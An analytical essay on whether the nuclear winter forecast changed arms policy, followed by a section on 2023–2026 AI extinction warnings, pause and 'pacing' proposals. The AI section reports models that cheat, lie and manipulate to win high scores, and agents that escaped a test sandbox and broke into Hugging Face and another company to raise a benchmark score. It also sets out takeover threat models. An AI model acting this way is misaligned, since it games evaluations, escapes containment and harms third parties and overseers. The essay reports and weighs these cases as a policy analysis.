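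The first half remains in dispute, because no one knows how a modern city would burn after a nuclear attack. Today's buildings contain more plastic and less exposed wood than those of 1945, and collapsed concrete may smother a fire or let it smolder and spread. Researchers do not know how much fuel most cities hold, how much soot it would produce, or how much of that soot rain would remove. The committee recommended better maps of urban fuel, new measurements of smoke from urban fires, and a project in which several teams simulate the same war scenarios with different models.

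The evidence still supports a serious risk of worldwide crop failure after a large war aimed at cities, because even a fraction of the predicted soot would be harmful. If only a tenth of the predicted 150 million tons reached the stratosphere, that would be three times the amount in the 2007 India–Pakistan study. The effects of a small war could range from famine to almost no change in the climate, depending on how much soot reached the stratosphere. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, in the organization's first study of the subject since 1988.

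## Whether nuclear winter changed nuclear policy

Sagan wanted governments to cut their arsenals until a nuclear winter was impossible. Four years after his warning, the superpowers agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, and the world now has less than a fifth of the warheads it had in the mid-1980s. Some people give the forecast part of the credit. The World, a public radio program, claims in an article that early acceptance of the theory "helped protect the world from actual nuclear war". Nobody has shown that a leader came close to starting a war and held back for fear of a nuclear winter, so only the smaller claim, that the forecast contributed to arms cuts, is worth testing.

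### What Gorbachev and Reagan said

The best evidence for an effect is Gorbachev's testimony. In an interview in New York on 5 September 2000, he said that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, and that "the knowledge of that was a great stimulus to us" (*Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia*, Salon, 2000). Because he had made the decisions himself, this is better testimony than anything Pugwash has for the test ban. But he was speaking fifteen years after he took power, he now led an environmental organization, and the interviewer had just asked him to compare nuclear weapons with environmental damage.

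Gorbachev had mentioned nuclear winter before, in August 1994, when the Russian scientist Yuri Smirnov interviewed him about taking control of the Soviet arsenal in 1985. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, quotes him as saying that a thousandth of the weapons could destroy all life on Earth, and "I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" He was recalling what he knew when he took office, to explain why receiving the nuclear button had not felt dramatic. He did not call the forecast a reason for disarming.

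Der Spiegel (2015) asked him why he had pushed for disarmament. He spoke of the distrust and hostility between the Soviet Union and the West, agreed that the cost of the arms race had played a role, and brought up the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. He also said that Soviet leaders had known the consequences of nuclear weapons for all of humanity, which could include a nuclear winter.

According to popular accounts of Sagan's life, Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been an influence. The story usually appears without a quotation from Gorbachev or a record of the meeting. Even if it is true, the two leaders had already signed their missile treaty by then, and the remark may have been little more than a compliment.

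Reagan's best-known reference to nuclear winter dates from 11 February 1985. In a clip used by Retro Report, a maker of short documentaries, he says that many reputable scientists expect no one to win a nuclear war "because we would wipe out the Earth as we know it", and then names nuclear winter. According to National Security Archive (2022), he also called it "theoretically possible". Reagan knew of the forecast and did not dismiss it.

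But Reagan had reached the main conclusion eighteen months before Sagan's article in Parade. In a radio address in April 1982, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He and Gorbachev used nearly the same words in their joint statement at Geneva in November 1985. One of Reagan's advisers thought this was a major change in Soviet policy, but Zubok writes that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had agreed on the point since the 1970s.

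### The Pentagon's answer

American officials could not easily dismiss the forecast, because their own scientists had found something similar. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) describes an internal study at the Livermore weapons laboratory from August 1983, before Sagan went public. The study estimated that a large war could cool the interiors of continents by up to 30 °C, but stressed its many uncertainties. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, later reported that in December 1984 the National Academy of Sciences judged the theory plausible and said that analysts of nuclear war should take it into account.

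Congress ordered the Defense Department to review the science and its implications for policy. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied in March with *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985). He discussed deterrence, new weapons, arms reductions, civil defense and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan to shoot down incoming missiles, partly from space. He concluded that the danger to the climate only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which American policy already aimed to do. He therefore considered deterrence and SDI still "fundamentally sound".

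Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, called the report "mostly mush", according to Malhotra and Jaworek, and Congress asked for a fuller one. The March 1986 version repeated the point about uncertainty and argued for modernizing Western forces quickly. It drew on the work of Edward Teller, Livermore's founder and a leading promoter of SDI. Teller had called the TTAPS conclusions speculative, but even he admitted in print that nobody had ruled out a nuclear winter.

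Pentagon officials briefed NATO in March 1985 and helped shape its position. Malhotra and Jaworek report that the alliance supported conferences at Erice in Sicily where Teller and others played down nuclear war's effects on the environment. NATO also stopped considering research on the effects of nuclear war for its science grants. This suggests that some officials took the theory seriously, since they probably wouldn't have discouraged research they thought harmless. They seem to have worried mostly about what the public would conclude from it.

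Military planners had not changed how they chose targets either. In 1985 the consulting firm Palomar finished a yearlong study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon office that dealt with the effects of nuclear weapons. Palomar found that planners did not consider how much smoke a given target would produce, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Malhotra and Jaworek know of no effect on plans for using nuclear weapons since then, but such plans are secret, so outsiders might not hear of a change.

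Less is known about the Soviet side. American intelligence analysts knew what Soviet leaders said about nuclear winter in public but not what they privately thought, according to a December 1984 assessment reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*. The political scientist Leon Gouré told Congress that he saw no public sign that nuclear winter had influenced Soviet military doctrine or civil defense. Scouras and colleagues date his testimony to 1984, though the hearing they cite seems to have taken place in October 1985. Either way, he testified before Gorbachev began to change that doctrine in 1986, so his testimony can't show why Gorbachev changed it.

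The forecast had some documented effects on policy. Congress funded several million dollars of research, demanded the two Pentagon reports, and passed a law requiring the government to seek joint studies with the Soviet Union. Federal agencies were still studying the subject in 1988, when they projected that a nuclear war would severely disrupt food supplies. Governments would not have done most of this without TTAPS, but none of it reduced the number of warheads.

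### Insiders who wanted changes

A few people close to the Pentagon thought Weinberger was wrong to see no need for change. J. J. Gertler, an analyst at RAND, a research organization that worked much of the time for the American military, considered the consequences in January 1985. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, because the Soviet army was larger. If nuclear explosions in Germany could ruin harvests in Iowa, an American president would be less willing to keep that promise, Europeans would have more reason to doubt it, and Soviet leaders might gamble on a conventional invasion.

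In *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*, Gertler (1985) also thought that the difference between "battlefield" weapons and larger ones would disappear, since any nuclear weapon might contribute to a global disaster. If the British or French arsenal alone could cause a nuclear winter, some Europeans would ask why they needed the American one. He recommended that the United States avoid striking cities and forests, and rely more on small nuclear weapons and accurate conventional ones. He also wanted presidents to know in advance how each strike would harm their own country. Because it would be dangerous for only one side to change its policy, he wanted the United States to persuade the Soviets to take nuclear winter seriously too.

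Gertler suggested that the United States might have to intervene more often abroad to keep other nuclear powers from fighting each other, and he did not argue for disarmament. Malhotra and Jaworek treat his paper as evidence of briefings inside the defense establishment, but that may give it too much weight, because RAND's analysts usually wrote such papers on their own time and RAND did not require rigorous review of them. The paper shows that an informed analyst thought the forecast should change targeting and alliance policy, but it does not show that senior officials considered his advice.

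Another RAND analyst, Philip Romero, expected less. In *Nuclear winter*, a 1984 paper with the same main title as the TTAPS study, he predicted that planners would stop holding weapons in reserve to attack cities, fight in smaller stages, and eventually use low-yield warheads that explode underground and start few fires. But he noted that engineers were already working on smaller, more accurate weapons, so nuclear winter might only speed up changes that were coming anyway. Later reductions in warhead size are therefore poor evidence that planners were worried about nuclear winter.

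### How everyone found support in the same forecast

Scouras and colleagues observe that officials repeatedly used nuclear winter to support what they already believed, as did Sagan, who wanted deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. Soviet officials said the theory proved that the American idea of a limited nuclear war was a delusion. According to Gouré, the only policy lesson they drew was that the United States should accept every Soviet arms control proposal.

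Reagan used nuclear winter to argue for SDI, since a warhead destroyed in flight can't set fire to a city. But the shield would have had to be extraordinarily good. If the Soviet Union had fired 8,000 warheads and American defenses had stopped 90% of them, the remaining 800 would still have been within Sagan's range for a climatic catastrophe. Palomar added that smoke and dust high in the atmosphere could interfere with the system's optical sensors, and warned that a country under attack might still retaliate massively, making a nuclear winter more likely.

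Weinberger argued that the prospect of nuclear winter made strong deterrence more necessary, because war would be more terrible. His argument has some merit, since leaders who expect to starve after winning have less reason to attack. But the same fear would restrain the side that threatens to retaliate, as Gertler pointed out, and a threat works only if the enemy believes it. Weinberger refused to count on nuclear winter to restrain the Soviets because he could not know what they believed about it. Scouras and colleagues suggest that the American government has a reason not to publicize the danger, because doing so might make the United States look afraid to use its weapons.

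The forecast was relevant to all these policies, so citing it is weak evidence that it changed someone's mind. Better evidence would be a leader whose goals changed after hearing it. Weinberger's and Teller's plainly didn't, and Reagan already hated nuclear weapons and wanted SDI. Gorbachev is the only important leader whose goals may have changed in this way.

### What moved Gorbachev

Zubok thinks Gorbachev disarmed mainly because of his plans for reform at home. Gorbachev wanted to raise living standards, which he could not do while matching every new American weapon. In 1986, before meeting Reagan at Reykjavik, he argued that the Soviet Union would otherwise be "pulled into an arms race that is beyond our capabilities" and would lose it. Zubok quotes discussions from that year in which Gorbachev talks about the economy, SDI and the politics of disarmament, and scientists' warnings do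 not come up in them. These records are better evidence of his motives than anything he later told journalists, though a leader trying to win over generals might well choose arguments about money.

In January 1986 Gorbachev made his most radical proposal, the abolition of all nuclear weapons by 2000. National Security Archive (2016) credits it with preparing the way for Reykjavik and the missile treaty. The plan came from Marshal Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, and Georgy Kornienko, a senior diplomat. They thought the Soviet Union could do without nuclear weapons more easily than the United States could.

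At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years. Gorbachev insisted that Reagan give up testing parts of his missile defense in space. Reagan refused, and the meeting broke up. If fear of nuclear winter had been decisive for either man, he would have found it very hard to give up that chance over tests of a system that did not yet exist. Each could have argued that he didn't trust the other side enough, but that would show how much other fears still mattered.

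The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 8 December 1987 eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Soviet leaders especially feared the American Pershing missiles in West Germany because they would arrive within minutes, leaving hardly any time to decide whether an alarm was real. That fear explains why the two sides began with these missiles. Nuclear winter does not explain the choice, because the treaty covered only about 4% of the superpowers' warheads and left them with many times more than they needed to burn each other's cities.

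Chernobyl probably affected Gorbachev more than any computer model did. His foreign minister, Shevardnadze, said that the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes". That summer Gorbachev told Richard Nixon in Moscow that a weak country could set off all its bombs on its own soil and slowly kill its stronger enemy. Sagan had similarly argued that smoke from a nuclear attack would kill the attackers too, but so soon after Chernobyl, Gorbachev was more likely thinking of radiation.

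The nuclear winter forecast might also have influenced policy indirectly, through public opinion and scientific advisers. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that American officials listened to critics of the arms race. Sagan was one of the most famous critics, but the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals had drawn its largest crowd in New York in June 1982, more than a year before his warning. In Moscow, the physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeyev joined Gorbachev's circle of advisers after the Geneva meeting. Both had contacts with Western scientists who opposed the arms race, so they could have explained the theory to him.

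Scouras and colleagues find "no definitive evidence" that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms cuts. That finding is fair, although historians rarely get definitive evidence about motives, and Gorbachev's statement in 2000 deserves some weight. The forecast probably gave him one more reason to dislike weapons he already wanted to eliminate. Without it, he and Reagan would very likely have signed the same treaty at about the same time.

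### The warheads and Sagan's threshold

Sagan's range of roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads offers another way to judge his influence, because governments that accepted it would have tried to get below it. The totals here are approximate and cover the whole world:

| Year | Warheads | Times the top of Sagan's range |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2,600 | 1.3 |
| 1986 | 65,000 to 70,000 | 33 to 35 |
| 2026 | 12,000 | 6 |

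When Russell and his fellow signatories issued their manifesto, the world already had more warheads than the top of Sagan's range, and nearly all of them were American. In the 1980s, even experts did not know how many warheads existed. On ABC in November 1983, former Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the American and Soviet total at 40,000. Sagan's figure was higher, and later estimates are higher still.

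About a fifth of the warheads in the 2026 figure are retired and awaiting dismantlement. The United States and Russia together keep some 3,500 ready for use on missiles and at bomber bases, still well above 2,000. The lowest limit they ever accepted was 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, or 3,100 in total, under the New START treaty of 2010, which expired in February 2026. There is no sign in these numbers that negotiators were aiming for Sagan's threshold.

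Most of the reduction in nuclear weapons also came after the Cold War ended, when the United States and Russia no longer needed so many and Russia could not afford to maintain its arsenal. Studies of a war between India and Pakistan have since cast doubt on the threshold for nuclear winter.

### The countries without nuclear weapons

The forecast had its clearest effect on governments that had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear winter would threaten Brazil or Indonesia even if no bomb fell within thousands of miles. In December 1986 the UN General Assembly asked for an expert study of nuclear winter. The experts delivered it in April 1988, but little came of it at the time. The Secretary-General thanked the experts and would not pass judgment on all aspects of their work (United Nations, 1988).

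The argument returned in 2013 and 2014, when Norway, Mexico and Austria held three conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. Most of the world's states attended. Besides effects on the climate, participants discussed burns, radiation, ruined infrastructure and lasting damage to health, and stressed that no government or international body could care for the victims of a nuclear war. Malhotra and Jaworek write that the conferences built on the research TTAPS had begun. By then, newer studies of a war between India and Pakistan had given distant countries a more specific reason to worry about their food supplies.

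These meetings led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the United Nations adopted in 2017 and which came into force in January 2021. It forbids its members to make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. In the preamble, the governments that wrote it cite dangers to the environment and food security among their reasons. This is evidence that fear of worldwide effects helped produce the treaty, although those governments also cited radiation and survivors' suffering, and many had wanted a ban for decades.

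More than 70 countries have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but none of the nine that have nuclear weapons has done so. The United States went to only one of the three conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, in Vienna in December 2014. Gertler had warned in 1985 that nuclear winter would matter to many nations not involved in the superpowers' dispute, and that the United States "ought not be seen as heedless of its consequences".

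## 2023 to 2026: AI catastrophe forecasts and the call for a halt

Sagan warned about weapons that already existed in the tens of thousands. People who warn of an AI catastrophe mostly worry about superintelligence, an AI system much better than people at nearly all mental work, which nobody has built yet. They have less to measure than he did. They also disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and whether to stop AI development or only slow it down.

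### Why some researchers expect everyone to die

Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well on many tasks, rather than by writing out its behavior line by line. Training therefore reinforces whatever earns a high score, including cheating that the engineers fail to notice. Paul Christiano co-invented a widely used training method and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that models increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get high scores, and that penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

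The pessimists then consider what a much more capable system would do with a goal its makers never intended. More computers and money would help it pursue almost any goal, and being switched off would hinder it. People would therefore be obstacles, even if the system were not hostile to them. If it were also far better than people at hacking, persuasion and designing weapons, they would probably lose a conflict with it.

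Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher in Berkeley who has written about this danger since the early 2000s, thinks humanity would get only one chance to avoid it. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he wrote in TIME in 2023 that nobody would survive this failure to learn from it.

Critics dispute every step. A system that cheats on tests may have no lasting goal at all, and its developers may find ways to correct it. But there is now some evidence for the first step. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they broke into at least two other companies, including the AI startup Hugging Face, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Christiano thinks this followed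 almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not try to take over completely. Those differences matter because that part of the argument still has the least evidence.

### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the first of the main warnings, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories within days, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter raised the possibility of losing control of civilization only as a question, so it contained hardly any forecast to check. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter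 Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to ban all AI research or the use of products already on the market.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In his TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he predicted that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted a full halt, with an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and no exception for militaries. He thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least thirty years. To enforce the ban, he wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

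In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The May statement follows the format of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and also presents extinction only as a risk. But three of the people who signed in 2023 ran companies that were building the technology, and they continued to build it, whereas none of Russell's co-signatories ran a hydrogen bomb program. Their signatures made it harder for critics to dismiss the warning as ignorant, though critics could more easily call it advertising for those companies.

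### A scenario with dates and a book without them

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI agents take over more and more of AI research, each generation speeds up work on the next, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the leading American company slows down long enough to regain control of its systems.

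Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the scenario's authors, introduced it online as "highly uncertain". On a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland later explained why they chose a detailed story. Vague claims are more likely to come true, he said, but specific ones are worth working out even when any single version is unlikely. Even if ten independent details are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. But the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median estimate when the group began writing, so it was more than an illustration. By publication his estimate was a year later, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another of the authors, carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

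Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares refused to give any date in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which appeared that September. The title states their condition and their forecast. They argued that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the path and the timing are not. For example, an ice cube in hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. Yudkowsky had also argued in a 2017 essay that even inventors are bad at predicting when their inventions will work, citing Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew.

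This is a good reason not to name a year. It is a weaker reason to be sure of the outcome. Like the thrown ball in *The Limits to Growth*, melting ice is something people have seen many times, whereas no one has seen a superintelligence. Because the forecast has no date, years without a catastrophe can't count against it, however many pass. Researchers can still test part of it by checking whether today's training methods produce systems with stable, unwanted goals, just as climate scientists could study soot without a nuclear war.

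Yudkowsky and Soares asked for an international treaty to stop the development of more capable AI and monitor large collections of advanced chips. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a less drastic demand, a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories, who included AI scientists, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, came closer to political balance than Russell's. The ban would apply only to superintelligence, but the statement did not include a way for a regulator to recognize such a system before someone had built it.

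### From halting to pacing

The main warnings of 2026 came from inside the companies and asked for less than a halt. In July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,224 employees of leading AI labs published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that they wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary.

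Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did ask for that in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI was starting to speed up the development of AI, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

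- Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Christiano also wants to slow down now, so that companies and governments have the security and rules they need to slow down more later. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks a swarm of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

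Some researchers worked on how to carry out a real halt. In October more than two dozen of them proposed a stop of about ten years, enforced through hardware. Two of them explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which leave out operations needed for efficient training but still let people run existing models. The plan relies on a few companies controlling much of the chip supply. It would be much less violent than airstrikes, but someone would still have to deal with the training chips already in data centers.

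| Warning | Date for the danger | Probability | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | None | None | Six-month pause on the largest systems |
| Yudkowsky in TIME (March 2023) | None | Close to certain, if anyone builds it | Halt |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | None | None | Make the risk a global priority |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | 2027 for superintelligence, 2030 for mass death in one ending | None for the whole story | None |
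| Yudkowsky and Soares (September 2025) | None | Close to certain, if anyone builds it | Halt |
| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | None | None | Conditional ban on superintelligence |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | None | None | Tools for slowing down |
| Amodei (September 2026) | 6 to 12 months for a giant botnet | None in the essay | Slowdown |

None of the four statements with hundreds of signatures includes a date or a probability, likely because so many people could not have agreed on one. Amodei gave a probability elsewhere. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that in 2025 he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. That phrase could cover much more than extinction, so his figure isn't directly comparable with Yudkowsky's. In the same article, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart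 Russell likened the companies' plans to Russian roulette, where the risk of death with one bullet in six chambers is lower than Amodei's one in four.

### How AI 2027 has fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that the quantities they could measure had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace held, an event that the scenario placed at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen after about 49 months, around May 2029. The estimate is rough because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI does more of the research.

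Authors who grade their own work may be lenient, but these two reported unflattering results. One concerned "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project conceded that its uplift estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because it had not yet seen a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The study found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, although they believed the tools had sped them up.

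The blog Second Thoughts examined the grading and highlighted a score of only 17% for uplift. One of the scenario's authors replied that the score was low mainly because the group had revised its estimate of the starting level, and much less because uplift had grown slowly. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the group had misjudged how much AI was helping when they wrote the scenario. The same author reported that, since the grading, company revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and company valuations, which had lagged, had about caught up.

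In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of AI through 2026 that *Introducing AI 2027* calls almost entirely right. Two of the misses it lists, American limits on chip exports to China and an AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy, happened sooner than he expected. The rise in AI propaganda he expected did not occur. He plainly foresaw the general direction of AI, but his friends chose the examples used to judge his forecast.

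None of this tests the scenario's most important claim, that AI will soon improve itself fast enough to escape human control. World3's match with past data also left its most important claim untested. There is some early evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own improvement. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated in the fall of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The faster pace could still level off, and it isn't evidence about whether people will lose control.

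The scenario's critics have also made predictions with deadlines. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a skeptic forecast that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of 2027 and that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself by then. The first prediction looks bad after the Hugging Face attack. Whether the second holds depends on what "meaningfully" means, though METR's estimate makes it harder to defend.

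### The case against stopping

Amodei himself opposes a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls it "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI could bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He promised to stop if he came to think otherwise. The benefits matter to him personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI does speed up medicine, a ten-year halt would lead to preventable deaths.

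His first reason is an argument against an American halt that China ignores, but not against an enforced international one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out in time if it can't. These are fair questions, since Amodei has put the chance of a very bad future at one in four.

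Amodei has a better argument about timing. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Supporters of the 2023 letter could answer that governments might have used the six months to write rules, but safety researchers probably learn more from 2026 models.

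Others doubt the danger itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions adopt new tools slowly. In their view, people will have time to add controls, and a system its owners can't control would be a bad product. They also warned that strict limits on who may develop AI would concentrate power. Prices have fallen and revenue has risen since then, but these trends don't settle how quickly AI will change society. The attacks of 2026, however, show that companies can lose control of a system before they sell it.

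Those attacks also have less alarming explanations. Meta blamed a misconfigured test for giving its model access to the internet, and Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, allows that the whole series might reflect ordinary negligence. If so, better security might fix the immediate problem without a slowdown. Romero also mentions the suspicion that Amodei wrote his September essay to promote Anthropic before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic raised $81 billion in that sale in November, so Amodei had a motive to make his product sound powerful. But that motive doesn't explain why OpenAI and other companies reported attacks that embarrassed them.

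The hardest objection to answer may be the practical one, that each company gains by racing ahead if its rivals slow down and loses by slowing down alone. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement to slow AI could be even harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

### What has changed decisions so far

The March 2023 letter did not lead to a pause. The leading labs kept training more powerful models, and Musk, who had signed it, announced a new AI company that July. No government adopted Yudkowsky's ban either. The May statement may have had slightly more influence. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at it very carefully, and about a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. He was already meeting the heads of AI companies by then, so the statement may only have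 made the summit easier to justify.

Anthropic did promise that September to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge like this is weak evidence of a policy effect, because the company dropped it once keeping it seemed likely to put it at a competitive disadvantage.

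OpenAI paused because of incidents that had already happened. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped again in September, after a model got around security controls to reach the internet without permission. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. Altman's explanation fits the timing, and the incidents are enough to explain the pauses without any forecast. Any software company would probably stop work if its product broke into another firm. Still, years of warnings may have led OpenAI's staff to see a broken test as something more serious.

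Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence that a forecast had influence. The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January, and Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted this. He also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. His September essay, which explains his reasoning, cites the Hugging Face attack and takes its main phrase from the employees' letter, which it links to. The essay is therefore documentary evidence that the letter influenced Amodei, though he was already worried. But Amodei both made the forecast and decided on the delay, so the delay doesn't show that his warning persuaded anyone else.

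The six-week delay was also a small step. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, it could make no progress for six weeks and still average a pace about 77% faster over the year. Amodei calls the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors were not worried, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced it.

Governments have agreed to less. In September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Amodei had proposed outside evaluators just before, and says the accord recommended similar steps across the industry. The accord is voluntary, so it reflects what the companies were willing to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators the same access as an employee, but Mowshowitz says even they have not fully provided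 it, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that month to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and do not mention slowing down. The incidents and public alarm of the preceding weeks probably encouraged the agreement, but the timing is the only evidence. When the two leaders met again in China in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the US treasury secretary. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. (SI, for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI.)

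The US and Chinese governments had already rejected a slowdown. Romero reports that Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called the essay a Cold War playbook. Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while wanting to keep restricting its access to advanced chips.

American politics may change this. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill from two progressive members of Congress that is much closer to a halt than anything Amodei has proposed. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, also wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and said in November that this "can't wait until 2027". Democrats won both houses that month and take control in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation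 In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills or jobs, since voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers. The law firm considers any AI legislation uncertain while Trump is president, and he has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

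## Whether past failed forecasts count against AI warnings

Many people who reject the AI warnings do so because of forecasts like Ehrlich's. Laid out step by step, their argument is:

1. Many confident forecasts of catastrophe have failed.
2. The AI warnings are forecasts of the same kind.
3. Nothing important sets them apart.
4. They therefore deserve little belief.

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), a newsletter article published the week of Yudkowsky's TIME essay, compares him to Ehrlich. It calls both men fatalists who are too invested in their positions to question them. It blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China, although both had older and stronger causes. It also quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world has to go on before people realize that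 "maybe it didn't end because that reason was wrong".

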